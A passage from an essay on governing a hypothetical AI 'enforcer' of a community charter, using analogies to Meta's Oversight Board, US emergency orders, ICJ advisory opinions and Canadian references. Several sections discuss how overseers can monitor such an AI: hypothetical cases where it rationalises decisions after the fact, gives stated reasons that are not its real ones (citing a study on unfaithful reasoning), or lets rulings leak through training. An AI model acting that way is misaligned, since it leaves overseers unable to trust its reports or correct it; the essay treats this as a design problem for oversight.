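The Oversight Board's decisions in 2026 follow the same pattern. Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026) describes a September ruling that required Facebook to take down deepfakes of two people, a Muslim campaigner and a councillor from Scotland. The Board added nine recommendations for Meta. The orders help those two people, but protection for later victims depends on how Meta responds to the recommendations. In June the Board gave its first ruling on permanent account bans. MLex's *Meta's account bans raise human-rights concerns, its Oversight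 Board says* (2026) describes the ruling as setting out principles for Meta and for rival platforms, over which the Board has no authority.

Overseers who give an AI enforcer case-only rulings need a separate way to comment on its charter. They could release the woman and, in the same document, recommend a clause on training debts. Someone other than the enforcer would have to accept or refuse the recommendation, because the charter is supposed to limit the enforcer's power, including its power over the charter itself.

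### Temporary orders that spread

An order can also gain wider force because the judges who issued it later insist that it applies beyond the original case. The US Supreme Court often rules on emergency requests about what should happen while a lawsuit continues. These interim orders do not finally decide who is right, and they frequently contain only a few sentences of reasons or none.

In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let President Trump keep two officials out of office while they challenged their dismissal. One had sat on the National Labor Relations Board and the other on a board that hears federal employees' appeals, and by statute he could remove them only for cause. A lower court then reinstated three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission whom he had also dismissed. In July, in *Trump v. Boyle*, the Supreme Court suspended that decision too, holding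 that *Wilcox* "squarely controlled" the request. It said that interim orders are not conclusive on the merits, but that they "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases".

Justice Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, dissented. She objected that the majority's only stated basis for the new order was an earlier order it had barely explained, and that next time it could cite two such orders.

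The dispute intensified in August, when the Court partly suspended a ruling by Judge William Young of Massachusetts about cancelled medical research grants. Four months earlier it had issued an interim order in a case about teacher-training grants, and Young had not treated that order as settling his case. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that lower-court judges may disagree with the Supreme Court but are "never free to defy" its decisions. Young apologised from the bench in September, saying he had not understood the emergency orders to be precedents. The next day another Massachusetts judge, Allison Burroughs, ruled for Harvard in its dispute over research funds, and wrote in a footnote that the Court's recent emergency orders had not been "models of clarity".

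The majority has a good argument. If two officials hold similar posts under similar statutes, it is hard to justify keeping one in office and the other out, just as it is hard to justify releasing the woman and holding the man. But an order without reasons gives a lower judge little help in deciding which cases are alike. Young had to guess which features of the earlier grant case had mattered to the Court.

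Overseers could put an AI enforcer in Young's position. Suppose they release the woman by a one-line order, the enforcer holds the man, and they then reprimand it for ignoring the order they gave a month before. The enforcer would sensibly treat every later order as a precedent, whatever the charter provides. It would also have to invent a holding for each one, since the overseers gave no reasons. A charter can reduce this risk by letting the overseers widen an order only through a new ruling that gives reasons and applies from then on. They should not be able to fault the enforcer for having followed the charter as written.

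### Keeping a ruling out of training and memory

In an AI system, a ruling can influence later cases even if nobody argues that it should. Suppose the woman's file stays among the past cases that the AI enforcer searches before deciding. When the man asks to leave, the search returns her file first because it is the most similar to his. The enforcer then reads her ruling before deciding his case, even if the charter gives it no force there.

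Training makes the influence harder to find. Developers may want to improve the enforcer by training it on its own closed cases, and they will naturally treat the overseers' orders as the correct answers. Afterwards the enforcer may be more inclined to release people with debts, and no one could stop this by deleting a single file. Developers can't reliably remove one example's influence from a trained model unless they train it again without that example.

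Darmon and Reed inadvertently show how strong this effect could be. They favour a court for AI models partly because, they report, recent research from Meta and Anthropic found that a few very good examples can teach a model to apply a moral norm in very different situations. This helps when overseers want their rulings to spread, but a model with this ability would also apply a ruling meant for only one person to cases the overseers never considered.

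A ruling that influences later cases in this way lacks the safeguards of a real precedent. When a precedent binds openly, the man can cite it, the enforcer can distinguish it and the overseers can overrule it. If the woman's ruling has merely changed the enforcer's inclinations, the man's community can't argue against it because nobody knows it played a part. Even if the overseers later decide they were wrong about her, the enforcer may still repeat their mistake.

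When a human reviewer at Meta finds that an image breaks the rules, Meta can add it to a Media Matching Service bank, which then automatically finds and removes other copies. In September 2020 a Colombian user posted a cartoon of police officers beating a man. Sixteen months later Meta removed it because it matched an image that had been wrongly added to the bank. The Oversight Board found that 215 people had appealed against removals of the same cartoon and 210 had won. Each successful appeal was in effect a case-only ruling, because it overturned one removal but left the image in the bank, so the system kept removing other copies. According to the Oversight Board, Meta took the cartoon out of the bank only after the case had reached the Board.

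The Board recommended that Meta review a stored image again when a high rate of appeals succeed. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* lists that recommendation as one Meta would implement in part, and the Oversight Board reports that Meta has since set up a team to manage the banks better and a way to detect sudden spikes in mistaken removals. An AI enforcer would need a similar way to detect mistakes, but it would be harder to trace those caused by a ruling spreading beyond its own case. An image bank matches copies of a stored picture, whereas a trained model can extend what it has learned to cases that are only loosely similar.

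A designer who wants rulings to be case-only in practice therefore has to keep past answers from the part of the system that decides new cases, while giving overseers and auditors the full archive. The deciding part could still consult an index of the questions it has referred before, without the answers. When the man asks to leave, the enforcer would see from the index that a training debt has come up before, and could refer his case too without learning how the woman's was decided.

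Developers would also have to keep the rulings out of the training data, along with every summary of them and any notes the enforcer made while carrying them out. Some traces will remain. The membership list shows that the woman left and the community's accounts show that she never paid, so an enforcer that needs both records for its work can infer the answer.

Developers can test for leaks by keeping a copy of the enforcer from before the ruling and giving the man's request to the old copy and the current version a hundred times each. If the old copy releases him in 60 runs and the current version in 90, the ruling is a likely cause of the difference, provided the developers changed nothing else. With a hundred runs each and release rates near one half, a gap of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance, so detecting smaller leaks takes more runs. Developers can also train another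 copy on a false record in which the overseers made the woman pay. If that copy releases the man less often than the current version does, the content of the ruling is influencing his case.

This separation means the developers give up some of their best material for improving the enforcer, the cases that it found hard and that humans decided for it. The man may also ask why he must wait when the woman could leave, and an enforcer that can't see her ruling can't tell him. If the developers can't keep the leaks small, the designer would do better to make the rulings persuasive guidance. The enforcer would then have to address the woman's ruling openly when it decides the man's case, and the man and his community could dispute how it treated that ruling.

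## Answers that guide without binding: the International Court of Justice

An AI enforcer that must address the woman's ruling but may depart from it is in roughly the same position as a government that receives an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice. The Court has given such opinions since 1948, and they are ordinarily not binding. Governments have acted on some and defied others, so their responses provide evidence about what leads people to follow a non-binding answer.

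### Judgments, opinions and who may ask

The Court decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and Article 59 of its Statute makes its judgments case-only rulings. If the losing state does not comply, the other can go to the UN Security Council.

The Court still treats its own past judgments as guidance. In 2008, in Croatia's genocide case against Serbia, it wrote that earlier decisions did not bind it but that it would depart from settled ones only for "very particular reasons". A majority that departs from one must publish those reasons, and any judge who disagrees can attach a dissent.

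Articles 65 to 68 of the Statute govern advisory opinions. The Court invites states and organisations that may have useful information to submit statements, delivers its opinion in open court, and follows the procedure for disputes where applicable. The same judges therefore do much the same work as for a judgment, though their answer usually states the law in general terms.

The International Court of Justice's advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (21 May 2026) restates who may request such opinions. The UN General Assembly and the Security Council may ask any legal question. Other UN organs and specialised agencies need the Assembly's authorisation, and their questions must fall within the scope of their own activities. States and individuals cannot ask. In 1996 the Court declined to answer the World Health Organization's question whether using nuclear weapons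 would be lawful, because the agency deals with the health effects of such weapons and not with their legality. On the same day it answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

The Court may also decline a question it has the power to answer, but only for "compelling reasons", and it has never found any. It may reword a question that is vague, badly worded or does not address the real legal issue.

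### The right-to-strike opinion

The 2026 opinion arose from a dispute within the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, in which governments, employers and workers all vote. The ILO's Convention No. 87 of 1948, ratified by 158 countries, lets workers and employers form organisations and run their own "activities", but it does not mention strikes. In 1959, a committee of independent experts that reviews how countries apply ILO treaties suggested that a ban on strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that the convention covers strikes.

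Employers began to object in 1989. They later argued that the experts had no authority to interpret the treaty, since the ILO's constitution gives that task to the Court. In 2012 employers and workers could not agree on which countries' violations to examine, and the conference committee responsible examined none that year. It has kept the right to strike out of its conclusions on individual cases ever since. The experts had given guidance for decades, but it stopped working once employers denied that anyone had to give it any weight. A charter can avoid that dispute by stating whose guidance the AI enforcer must consider.

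In July 2023 the workers' group proposed asking the Court whether the convention protects the right to strike, and whether the experts could say so and define the right's limits. The Governing Body, the ILO's executive, sent only the first question, on 10 November 2023. HAMK's *ILO*, a union-side account, reports that 19 governments voted with the 14 workers' delegates and 7 with the 14 employers' delegates, a total of 33 to 21, while 2 governments abstained. The dossier that the ILO (2023) sent to the Court reports that the next day the Governing Body decided not to put a new standard on strikes on the agenda of the ILO's 2024 conference, and to consider follow-up once it had the Court's opinion.

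It had asked for an urgent answer and waited thirty months, far longer than an AI enforcer could leave a member at the gate.

One participant urged the International Court of Justice not to answer, arguing that doing so would settle a dispute between employers and workers without their consent. The Court replied that the ILO had already tried to negotiate, that its constitution provides for such referrals, and that judges cannot speculate about the effects of an opinion. Other participants wanted the question broadened to cover the limits of the right and who may set them. The Court refused because the Governing Body had deliberately removed the question about the experts' powers, and restoring it would replace the ILO's choice with the judges'.

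That deference made sense because employers, workers and governments had all voted on the wording. The Court also heard from international federations of employers and workers, and from 18 countries. When an AI enforcer drafts a question alone, its overseers have less reason to defer to its wording and should be more willing to rewrite it.

The Court held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. It reasoned that a strike is an activity in the ordinary sense of the word, that a treaty's silence on a subject does not by itself exclude it, and that strikes serve the convention's purpose of improving working conditions. Most of the convention's members had accepted the experts' view, but several had challenged it, so the judges could not treat that view as one they all shared. The drafting records were inconclusive.

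The Court said it could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies, which include the experts, but it used those views only to confirm an answer it had already reached. Guidance used this way does not constrain anyone. An AI enforcer could likewise decide first and then cite whichever past rulings support its decision.

Orlando Advocate's *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court*, a reprint of a UN News report, quotes two of the four dissenters. Judge Tomka thought that the convention protects the formation and internal running of organisations, and that the majority had stretched it beyond what states had agreed to. Judge Xue called the result "an exercise of human rights advocacy rather than treaty interpretation". *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?* (Pradhan, 2026) accepts the Court's answer but questions its reasoning. Reasoning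 matters more for an advisory opinion than for a binding order, because a government with no duty to obey can cite weak reasoning as grounds for ignoring the result.

The Court also declined to fix the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right to strike. A government that requires hospital staff to give thirty days' notice of a strike cannot tell from the opinion whether it complies. Unions and employers could therefore each find some support in the opinion. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC, 2026) said that it "restores legal certainty", while Mondaq's *International Court Of Justice Recognizes The Right To Strike*, written for employers, calls the open scope critical.

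Overseers who answer in such general terms would leave an AI enforcer the same freedom. If they said only that the charter protects the right to leave even with a training debt, the enforcer could follow that guidance and still keep the man in the community by making him give a year's notice.

### What the ILO did next

UN News (2026) reported in May that the Governing Body would probably take up the opinion in November. On 16 November it gave the ILO's Director-General a second term, according to Xinhua's *Gilbert F. Houngbo re-elected as ILO Director-General* (2026). The same day, it closed a 2012 complaint against Guatemala over violence against trade unionists and other alleged breaches of Convention No. 87. Infobae's *La queja laboral que Guatemala enfrentó durante 14 años ante la OIT* (2026) adds that Guatemala must report every year until 2029. Searches in English, Spanish and French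 found no account of any decision about the opinion, so its effect inside the ILO remains unknown.

Outside the ILO, unions used the opinion within a day. The Canadian Labour Congress, the country's main union federation, cited it in *Canada's unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026) to warn against weakening the Canada Labour Code. Daily Tribune's *Labor group seeks stronger protection for striking workers* (2026) describes a Philippine union coalition that cited it when asking Congress to ban dismissals and damages claims over peaceful strikes. In *'Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards'*, Novitz and Hendy (2026) use it to criticise the approach of both Conservative and Labour governments in Britain. These requests come from people who already wanted the change. So far they show that the opinion is useful in argument, but not that it has changed any country's law.

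### Where the weight comes from

Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* credits advisory opinions with "an enormous legal, political and moral weight". Most of that weight comes from other institutions, which can act on an opinion even when the government it criticises will not. For example, Paul van der Heijden, a labour law expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations’ top court says right to strike is protected* (2026), said that the opinion on the right to strike "is important when you go to court".

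A political body can add its endorsement to an advisory opinion, as the General Assembly did with the Court's climate opinion of July 2025. The Assembly had requested the opinion by consensus in 2023. The judges advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate and that a state which breaches them is responsible under international law. In 2026 Vanuatu proposed a resolution endorsing the opinion, and the Assembly adopted it by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa lists the opponents as the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia, Israel, Iran, Yemen, Liberia and Belarus. The American delegate objected to what she called inappropriate political demands about fossil fuels.

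The opinion remained non-binding after the vote, but 141 governments are now on record in favour, and each will find it harder to tell a judge that the Court got the law wrong. The opponents included the world's three largest oil producers, for whom compliance would be especially expensive, so a majority's endorsement has the least influence on the states that would have to do the most to comply.

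A tribunal can go further, as one did with the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean. Britain detached the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make room for an American military base. In February 2019 the Court advised the General Assembly, by 13 votes to 1, that the separation was unlawful and that Britain must end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The Assembly then demanded that Britain withdraw within six months. Britain did not, and pointed out that the opinion was only advisory.

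Mauritius, meanwhile, was asking a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to draw its maritime boundary with the Maldives. The two countries had a boundary to draw only if Mauritius owned the Chagos Islands. The Maldives objected that the chamber could not assume this, because Britain claimed the islands and was not a party to the case. In January 2021 the chamber rejected the objection. It accepted that the Court's advisory opinion was not binding, but held that the Court's findings still had legal effect and that Mauritius's sovereignty followed from them. It drew the boundary in 2023.

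A binding judgment thus rested partly on a non-binding answer. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius and lease back the base for 99 years. Britain had other reasons to settle, including doubts about the base's legal future, so nobody can say how much of the change the opinion caused.

Britain's objection to the procedure still has some merit. It had never agreed to let the Court decide its dispute with Mauritius, yet the General Assembly's request for an opinion led to much the same result. The Court answered that it was helping the Assembly with decolonisation, which is the Assembly's business. But once a second tribunal treats an opinion as settled law, the opinion has the effect of a judgment. Overseers who issue non-binding guidance should expect others to rely on it, and should hear from the people it would hurt before issuing it.

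### Agreeing in advance to accept the answer

States can also promise beforehand to treat an opinion as final. Section 30 of the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations requires the UN to ask the Court for an advisory opinion when it has a dispute with a member state, and requires both sides to accept the opinion "as decisive". The opinion remains advisory under the Court's Statute, and the duty to follow it comes from the convention.

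Two cases show why that promise matters. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was investigating threats to judicial independence on behalf of the UN when companies sued him in Malaysia over remarks in a magazine interview. In 1999 the Court advised, by 14 votes to 1, that he was immune from the lawsuits. Malaysia had joined the convention without reservations, so it had to accept the Court's opinion.

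Ten years earlier, Romania had stopped Dumitru Mazilu, who was writing a report for a UN human rights body, from travelling to Geneva. The Court advised unanimously that the same convention protected him. But Romania had joined the convention with a reservation to section 30, so it had no duty to treat the opinion as decisive. Its government fell a week after the opinion, so whether Romania would have complied is unknown.

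Article 37 of the ILO's constitution uses a similar phrase, providing that disputes about the meaning of an ILO convention "shall be referred for decision" to the Court. Lawyers and reporters have generally described the strike opinion as non-binding, but an ILO member that dismissed it as mere advice would have to explain why Article 37 uses the word "decision". A charter should make clear whether the answers it provides for are binding.

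Section 30 suits an AI enforcer best when a dispute is about the enforcer's own powers. The convention's drafters did not want the UN or a member state to judge the UN's immunities. If a member claims that the AI enforcer has no right to read her letters, the enforcer should have to accept the overseers' answer rather than weigh it against its own opinion. The charter could make answers on the enforcer's powers decisive and leave answers on other subjects as guidance.

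### An opinion that Israel rejected

In July 2004 the Court advised the General Assembly, by 14 votes to 1, that Israel's barrier inside the occupied West Bank was unlawful, and that Israel must stop building it and take down what it had built there. The Assembly voted 150 to 6 to demand that Israel comply. Israel rejected the opinion and continued building.

Israel's Supreme Court considered the opinion more carefully. In *Mara'abe v. Prime Minister of Israel* (2005), Palestinian villagers challenged the barrier's route around the settlement of Alfei Menashe. The judges said the opinion deserved weight as an interpretation by international law's highest court, but they declined to follow its conclusion. They said the International Court had lacked the facts about Israel's security needs, and that a court had to examine the route section by section. They then ordered the government to reconsider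 the section around Alfei Menashe because it did too much harm to the villagers.

This is close to what persuasive guidance requires. The Israeli court considered the opinion, said where it disagreed and gave a reason that outsiders could check. Judge Buergenthal, the lone dissenter in The Hague, had also complained about missing facts. Critics could answer that Israel had chosen to argue only about whether the International Court should take the case, and so had withheld much of the evidence that its own judges later said was missing.

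But the court that judged Israel's departure from the opinion was Israel's own. It improved one stretch of the barrier's route and left most of the barrier standing. However conscientious its judges were, the villagers had no one else to turn to who could compel Israel to follow the opinion.

### What an AI enforcer would owe to guidance

Suppose that the woman's ruling is persuasive guidance and the man with the same bill asks to leave. A duty to consider the ruling means little unless someone can check that the enforcer performed it. Before it acts, the enforcer should therefore make a log entry that records:

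- the earlier rulings it found, and which of them comes closest to the man's case;
- the result that this ruling would give him;
- whether it is departing because his case differs or because it thinks the ruling was wrong;
- its reason, in terms general enough to apply to other members;
- what he stands to lose, and whether anyone could undo the harm later.

The log should record differences of fact separately from disagreements because they call for different responses. If the enforcer says the man's case differs, a reviewer can compare the two files. But if it says the overseers misread the charter, only the overseers can sensibly reply, and they may want to withdraw the ruling for everyone.

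A general reason also commits the enforcer to applying it in later cases. If it holds the man because his community has only thirty members and would suffer if he left, it has to hold the next member of a community that size, or explain why not. An auditor can search the log for cases where the enforcer ignored its own reason.

Having to write reasons restrains a human judge partly because it takes effort and puts her reputation at stake. An AI enforcer can produce a fluent reason for any result in seconds, so the requirement will hardly discourage it from departing from guidance. The stated reason may also not be the real one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer in test questions. When the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.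 Newer models may disclose more, but a charter shouldn't depend on that.

Reviewers can test a stated reason by changing the fact it relies on. For example, they could change the size of the community in the man's file from thirty members to three thousand, then give the file to a copy of the enforcer. If the copy still holds him, the size of the community probably did not decide his case.

Reviewers should also look at departures together, since each may seem reasonable when read alone. Suppose guidance favours the member in half of the cases it covers and the community in the other half, and the enforcer departs from it 20 times. If it departed without regard to who gained, the chance that 18 or more departures would go against members is about 1 in 5,000. Such a pattern would give reviewers good grounds to suspect a bias that no single entry revealed.

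None of this constrains the enforcer much if it alone decides whether its reasons for not following an answer are good enough. Members will then get nearly the same treatment as if the overseers had never answered. In 2019, Britain likewise decided for itself that the Chagos opinion did not require it to leave the islands.

If anything, the comparison with states overstates how well guidance would work on an AI enforcer. When a government defies the Court, other governments, tribunals, newspapers and its own voters can use the opinion against it. Members who live under a single AI enforcer may have no other institution to turn to, and the enforcer may not care what anyone thinks of it. The charter therefore has to create the outside pressure that international politics puts on states.

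The simplest way is to let the man challenge any departure from the earlier ruling that hurts him, before overseers who decide the point afresh. Until they answer, the enforcer should follow that ruling, which here means letting him go. His community would bear the risk that the overseers later side with the enforcer, but it could still claim the money from him, whereas he could never get back the months spent waiting. Where following the earlier ruling would cause irreversible harm, for example by releasing someone who has threatened to kill a neighbour, the charter should allow a short delay and require the overseers to answer within days.

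Such review takes the overseers time, though less than deciding every case would, because they see only the departures. But if every contested departure needs their approval, the enforcer is close to being bound by precedent and keeps mainly the right to argue, case by case, that the overseers were wrong. A designer who wants to give the enforcer more freedom can limit review to departures that cause serious harm and check a random sample of the others, but some members will then lose the benefit of a ruling for reasons that no human has read.

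## Answers that are advisory in law and followed in practice: Canadian references

Britain and Israel could set aside an advisory opinion because the International Court of Justice had no later case in which to enforce its view against them. Canadian governments can rarely do the same. Canadian courts have answered abstract questions since the 1870s, and their answers are not legally binding. Yet Puddister (2019), in *A Question They Can't Refuse?*, found no documented example of a Canadian government flagrantly ignoring one.

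### How a government asks

Canadian lawyers call the procedure a reference. Under section 53 of the Government of Canada's *Supreme Court Act* (1985), the federal cabinet may ask the Supreme Court about the meaning of the constitution, the validity of any federal or provincial law, or a power that no government has used yet. It may also ask about any other matter, and the judges can't object that the question is unimportant. The minister of justice proposes the questions to cabinet, and Parliament has no formal part in drafting them, according to the Library of Parliament. A provincial cabinet can put questions to the province's highest court and then appeal to the Supreme Court. These governments can all refer questions without a real dispute, which a US federal court would require.

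The attorney general of Canada argues the federal government's side. If the question concerns a province's law or interests, its attorney general must receive notice and may argue too. The Court can also notify other interested people, who then have a right to be heard. When nobody appears for an affected interest, the Court may ask a lawyer to argue for it at public expense. It did so in the 1998 reference on whether Quebec could leave Canada, which Quebec's government boycotted.

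The judges must answer each question and give reasons, and those who disagree publish their own reasons. Early answers were much less detailed. In 1876 the Senate asked whether a bill to incorporate a Catholic teaching order fell within federal power, and within days the Court replied with two paragraphs, giving no reasons and having heard no lawyers. Parliament could learn little about its own powers from such answers, and in 1891 it required reasons and let the Court hear the people concerned. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *The Reference Procedure* (2012) calls the modern process "nearly indistinguishable from the normal appeal process".

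The reference procedure is also fairly quick. According to Puddister, one of the fastest references, a 2014 question about who could sit on the Supreme Court, took five months. A Saskatchewan question on marriage commissioners took about seventeen.

### The 1912 decision

Several judges disliked giving advisory opinions. When the federal cabinet asked about the powers of provincially incorporated companies, most of the Supreme Court agreed to hear the questions because it would only be giving advice. Justice Idington dissented in 1910 because he thought advisory duties would degrade the Court and destroy the separation between judges and politicians. Seven of the nine provinces then appealed to the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, Canada's final court of appeal until 1949.

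The Privy Council dismissed the appeal in May 1912. Canada's constitution did not mention references, so the judges first had to decide how to treat its silence. They held that explicit text settles the matter, but that a court should not presume a power is missing just because the text doesn't mention it. Lefroy (1914) put the decision at the front of *Leading Cases in Canadian Constitutional Law* because of this rule. The judges then had to explain why the power did not corrupt the Court. Lord Loreburn said the answers were "only advisory" and would have no more effect than the opinions of the government's own lawyers. A court that only advises takes away nobody's rights and can change its mind when a real case arrives.

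That accurately described what Canadian judges had been saying. In 1894 Justice Taschereau had written that the Court's answers would bind no one, "not even those who give them". In 1912 an Ontario judge took such statements literally in *Kerley*, a case about Sunday work, and refused to accept that an answer the Supreme Court had given in 1905 was the law. Rubin's *The Nature, Use and Effect of Reference Cases in Canadian Constitutional Law*, which surveys cases up to the late 1950s, found no other case since 1891 in which a court had repudiated a reference answer.

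### How the advice came to be followed

Canadian courts came to follow reference answers without anyone deciding that the answers should bind. Rubin shows that lawyers in the 1920s stopped pointing out that the answers were only advisory, and that judges cited them alongside ordinary judgments until people no longer noticed the difference.

By 1942, even a government that had lost a reference assumed that the answer would take effect. The Supreme Court had advised that an Alberta law stopping creditors from suing without a permit exceeded the province's powers. The legislature then rushed through a second law to keep the lawsuits on hold while it tried to appeal. It would not have needed the second law if the Court's answer was only advice, because the first would still have been in force. Alberta's highest court found the second law invalid too, and complained that it set "at nought the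 judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada". Three years later, Justice Rinfret conceded that a reference answer was "not a judgment in the true sense" but held that the Court should treat it as binding.

In 1957 the Supreme Court held that earlier reference answers about the Canadian Pacific Railway's taxes had not finally settled the dispute between the railway and several towns, which had not been heard in the reference. The towns could argue the point again, but the Court then agreed with the earlier answers. A reference therefore still lacks the finality that a case-only ruling has between its own parties, although it influences later cases and a case-only ruling does not.

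In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada, in *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, had to defend the reference power again. It held that nothing in the constitution barred it from giving advice. It did not repeat the argument that advice is harmless because it binds no one, and Puddister suspects the reason was that the answers had become advisory in name only.

The cabinet had asked whether Quebec could secede unilaterally under Canadian or international law. The Court answered that it could not under either. It added that if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave, on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have a duty to negotiate. Nobody had asked about that duty, but it became the most influential part of the answer. The federal and Quebec governments both said they were pleased. In 2000 Parliament passed the Clarity Act, under which the House of Commons judges whether a referendum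 question and majority are clear. Quebec responded with its own law, which treats half the votes plus one as enough.

If a charter makes abstract answers binding, it can be hard to tell which parts of an answer bind. A later court can disregard anything in an ordinary ruling that falls outside its holding, but a reference decides no one's case, so it has no outcome from which to identify a holding. It was therefore unclear whether the duty to negotiate in the Quebec Secession Reference was part of the answer or an aside, and politicians treated it as law before that was settled. An AI enforcer would have the same trouble with an abstract answer from its overseers, so they should mark which sentences they mean it to apply.

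A more recent reference shows how a government complies with an answer it dislikes. The Impact Assessment Act of 2019 set up federal reviews of large projects such as mines and dams. Alberta's cabinet asked its Court of Appeal whether the Act was constitutional, and in 2022 four of the five judges answered that it was not. In October 2023 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that the main part of the scheme exceeded Parliament's powers because it let federal officials decide whether projects could go ahead based on matters under provincial authority. The Court upheld the part covering projects that federal bodies carry out or finance on federal land or abroad.

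The opinion left the Act in force, but within two weeks the federal government had stopped using the minister's power to add projects to the review list and had published interim guidance. In June 2024 Parliament amended the Act to confine reviews to more than negligible adverse effects in areas of federal jurisdiction. Alberta thought the changes were too small and referred the amended Act to its Court of Appeal that November. So the federal government decided for itself how much to change after losing, as an AI enforcer might after an unwelcome answer, but Alberta could send the result straight back to court.

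Puddister's finding on compliance should be treated with some caution. A government that narrows a law slightly less than it should would not be "flagrantly" defying the answer. Governments also choose what to refer, and they may avoid asking when they aren't prepared to accept an unfavourable answer. But they obeyed some answers that blocked what they wanted. Stephen Harper's Conservatives had promised for years to reform the Senate, and they gave up after the Court advised in 2014 that they could not do it without the provinces. In *Courts Without Cases* (2019), which Puddister quotes, the constitutional scholar Carissima Mathen describes a tension between references' "formal and practical status". Puddister goes further and calls the distinction between references and other decisions essentially meaningless. The 1957 tax case shows that this is slightly overstated, at least for people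 who were never heard.

### When judges refuse to answer

Section 53 requires the Court to answer every question and has no provision for refusing, but the judges occasionally refuse. Puddister examined all 97 references that provincial appeal courts and the Supreme Court decided between 1949 and 2017. The courts answered every question in 81.4 per cent of them. In 17 cases they declined to answer at least one question. Governments asked an average of 3.33 questions per reference and got 2.84 answers.

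In 11 of the 17 refusals, the court declined to answer a question because an earlier answer had made it pointless. Governments often ask first whether a whole law is invalid and only then about particular sections, so a court that answers yes to the first question may give no guidance on the sections. Similarly, an AI enforcer that first asked whether a debt may ever delay a departure could be told no and never learn whether a community may ask for repayment in instalments after the departure.

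The judges lacked information in six cases. In 1992 the Supreme Court told Alberta that nobody could answer one of its four-part tax questions "with any assurance of correctness", because it concerned provincial bodies that Alberta had not specified. In 1983 the Court complained that New Brunswick had sent "extremely flimsy material" about a proposed criminal court, without even a draft bill, but it still answered.

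Only two refusals were made because the question was inappropriate (two cases count under two reasons each, so the figures add up to more than 17). One was the refusal to answer the fourth question in the Same-Sex Marriage Reference of 2004. The federal cabinet had asked three questions about its draft bill to let same-sex couples marry. It then added a fourth, on whether the existing restriction of marriage to opposite-sex couples was consistent with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of Canada's constitution that protects individual rights. Courts in several provinces had already held that it was not, the federal government had accepted those rulings, and same-sex couples had married.

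The Supreme Court upheld the core of the bill but declined to answer the fourth question. It reasoned that the government meant to legislate whatever the answer was, and that couples had relied on the earlier judgments. It added that an answer in favour of the old restriction would cast doubt on those judgments without being able to overturn them. This last reason is hard to reconcile with the 1912 view that an advisory opinion has no more effect than a letter from a government lawyer, since such a letter could not cast doubt on anyone's marriage.

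Grant Huscroft, whom Puddister cites, thought the judges refused to answer to avoid a controversy that would have brought them abuse whichever way they answered. John McEvoy argued that the statute gave them no discretion to refuse, and he has the better case on the text. Puddister defends the refusals on practical grounds, arguing that because the answers are followed like judgments, the judges need some of the control over their docket that they have in ordinary cases. She suggests that they could at least insist on a draft bill.

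Her argument also applies to overseers whose guidance is likely to be treated as binding. They need the power to decline more than Canadian judges do, because an AI enforcer could rephrase a declined question hundreds of times in a few hours. A government whose question is declined must persuade its cabinet to try again, and Alberta apparently never resubmitted its tax question. The charter should bar the AI enforcer from asking again unless the facts have changed or a real member is waiting for a decision.

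### One answer from 1990 to 2018

In 1990 the Supreme Court answered a reference from Manitoba about two criminal laws on prostitution, which was itself legal. One banned keeping a brothel, and the other banned communicating in public to buy or sell sex. The Court upheld both by four votes to two. It accepted that the second law restricted free expression but found the restriction justified.

Twenty years later Terri-Jean Bedford and two other women challenged both laws in an Ontario trial court, along with a ban on living off a prostitute's earnings. They argued that the laws made legal work dangerous by stopping them from working indoors, hiring a guard or talking to a client long enough to judge whether he was violent. The trial judge, Susan Himel, held that the 1990 answer did not prevent her from agreeing with them, and she struck down all three laws.

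The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that result in *Canada v. Bedford* (2013) and suspended the effect for a year so that Parliament could respond. It acknowledged that reference opinions may not be legally binding and observed that courts follow them in practice. It then applied the same test that it would have applied to any of its judgments. A trial judge may reconsider a settled point in two situations:

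- The case raises a new legal issue, either because nobody argued it before or because the law has developed significantly since.
- The circumstances or the evidence have changed in a way that "fundamentally shifts the parameters of the debate".

The women met the first condition because the 1990 majority had considered liberty but had not ruled on personal security, and because courts had since developed new tests for laws that are too broad or do disproportionate harm. But the Court held that the 1990 opinion had settled the free expression question and bound Himel, an Ontario judge, even though it had been given two decades earlier as advice to Manitoba's cabinet.

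Trial judges soon tested the limits of the second condition. Police in New Brunswick had fined Gérard Comeau in 2012 for bringing home more beer and spirits from Quebec than provincial law allowed. The constitution requires goods from one province to be "admitted free" into the others, but in 1921 the Supreme Court had read this as a ban on customs duties only. A historian testified that the drafters of 1867 had wanted much freer trade. The trial judge treated his testimony as a fundamental change in the evidence, departed from the 1921 ruling and acquitted Comeau.

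In *R. v. Comeau* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the trial judge and held that the exception to binding precedent is narrow. New evidence must show that the social conditions behind the original decision have changed profoundly. One expert's new opinion about what the drafters wanted is not enough, because it only reinterprets old facts. The 1921 ruling came from an ordinary lawsuit, so the same narrow exception now applies to both judgments and reference answers.

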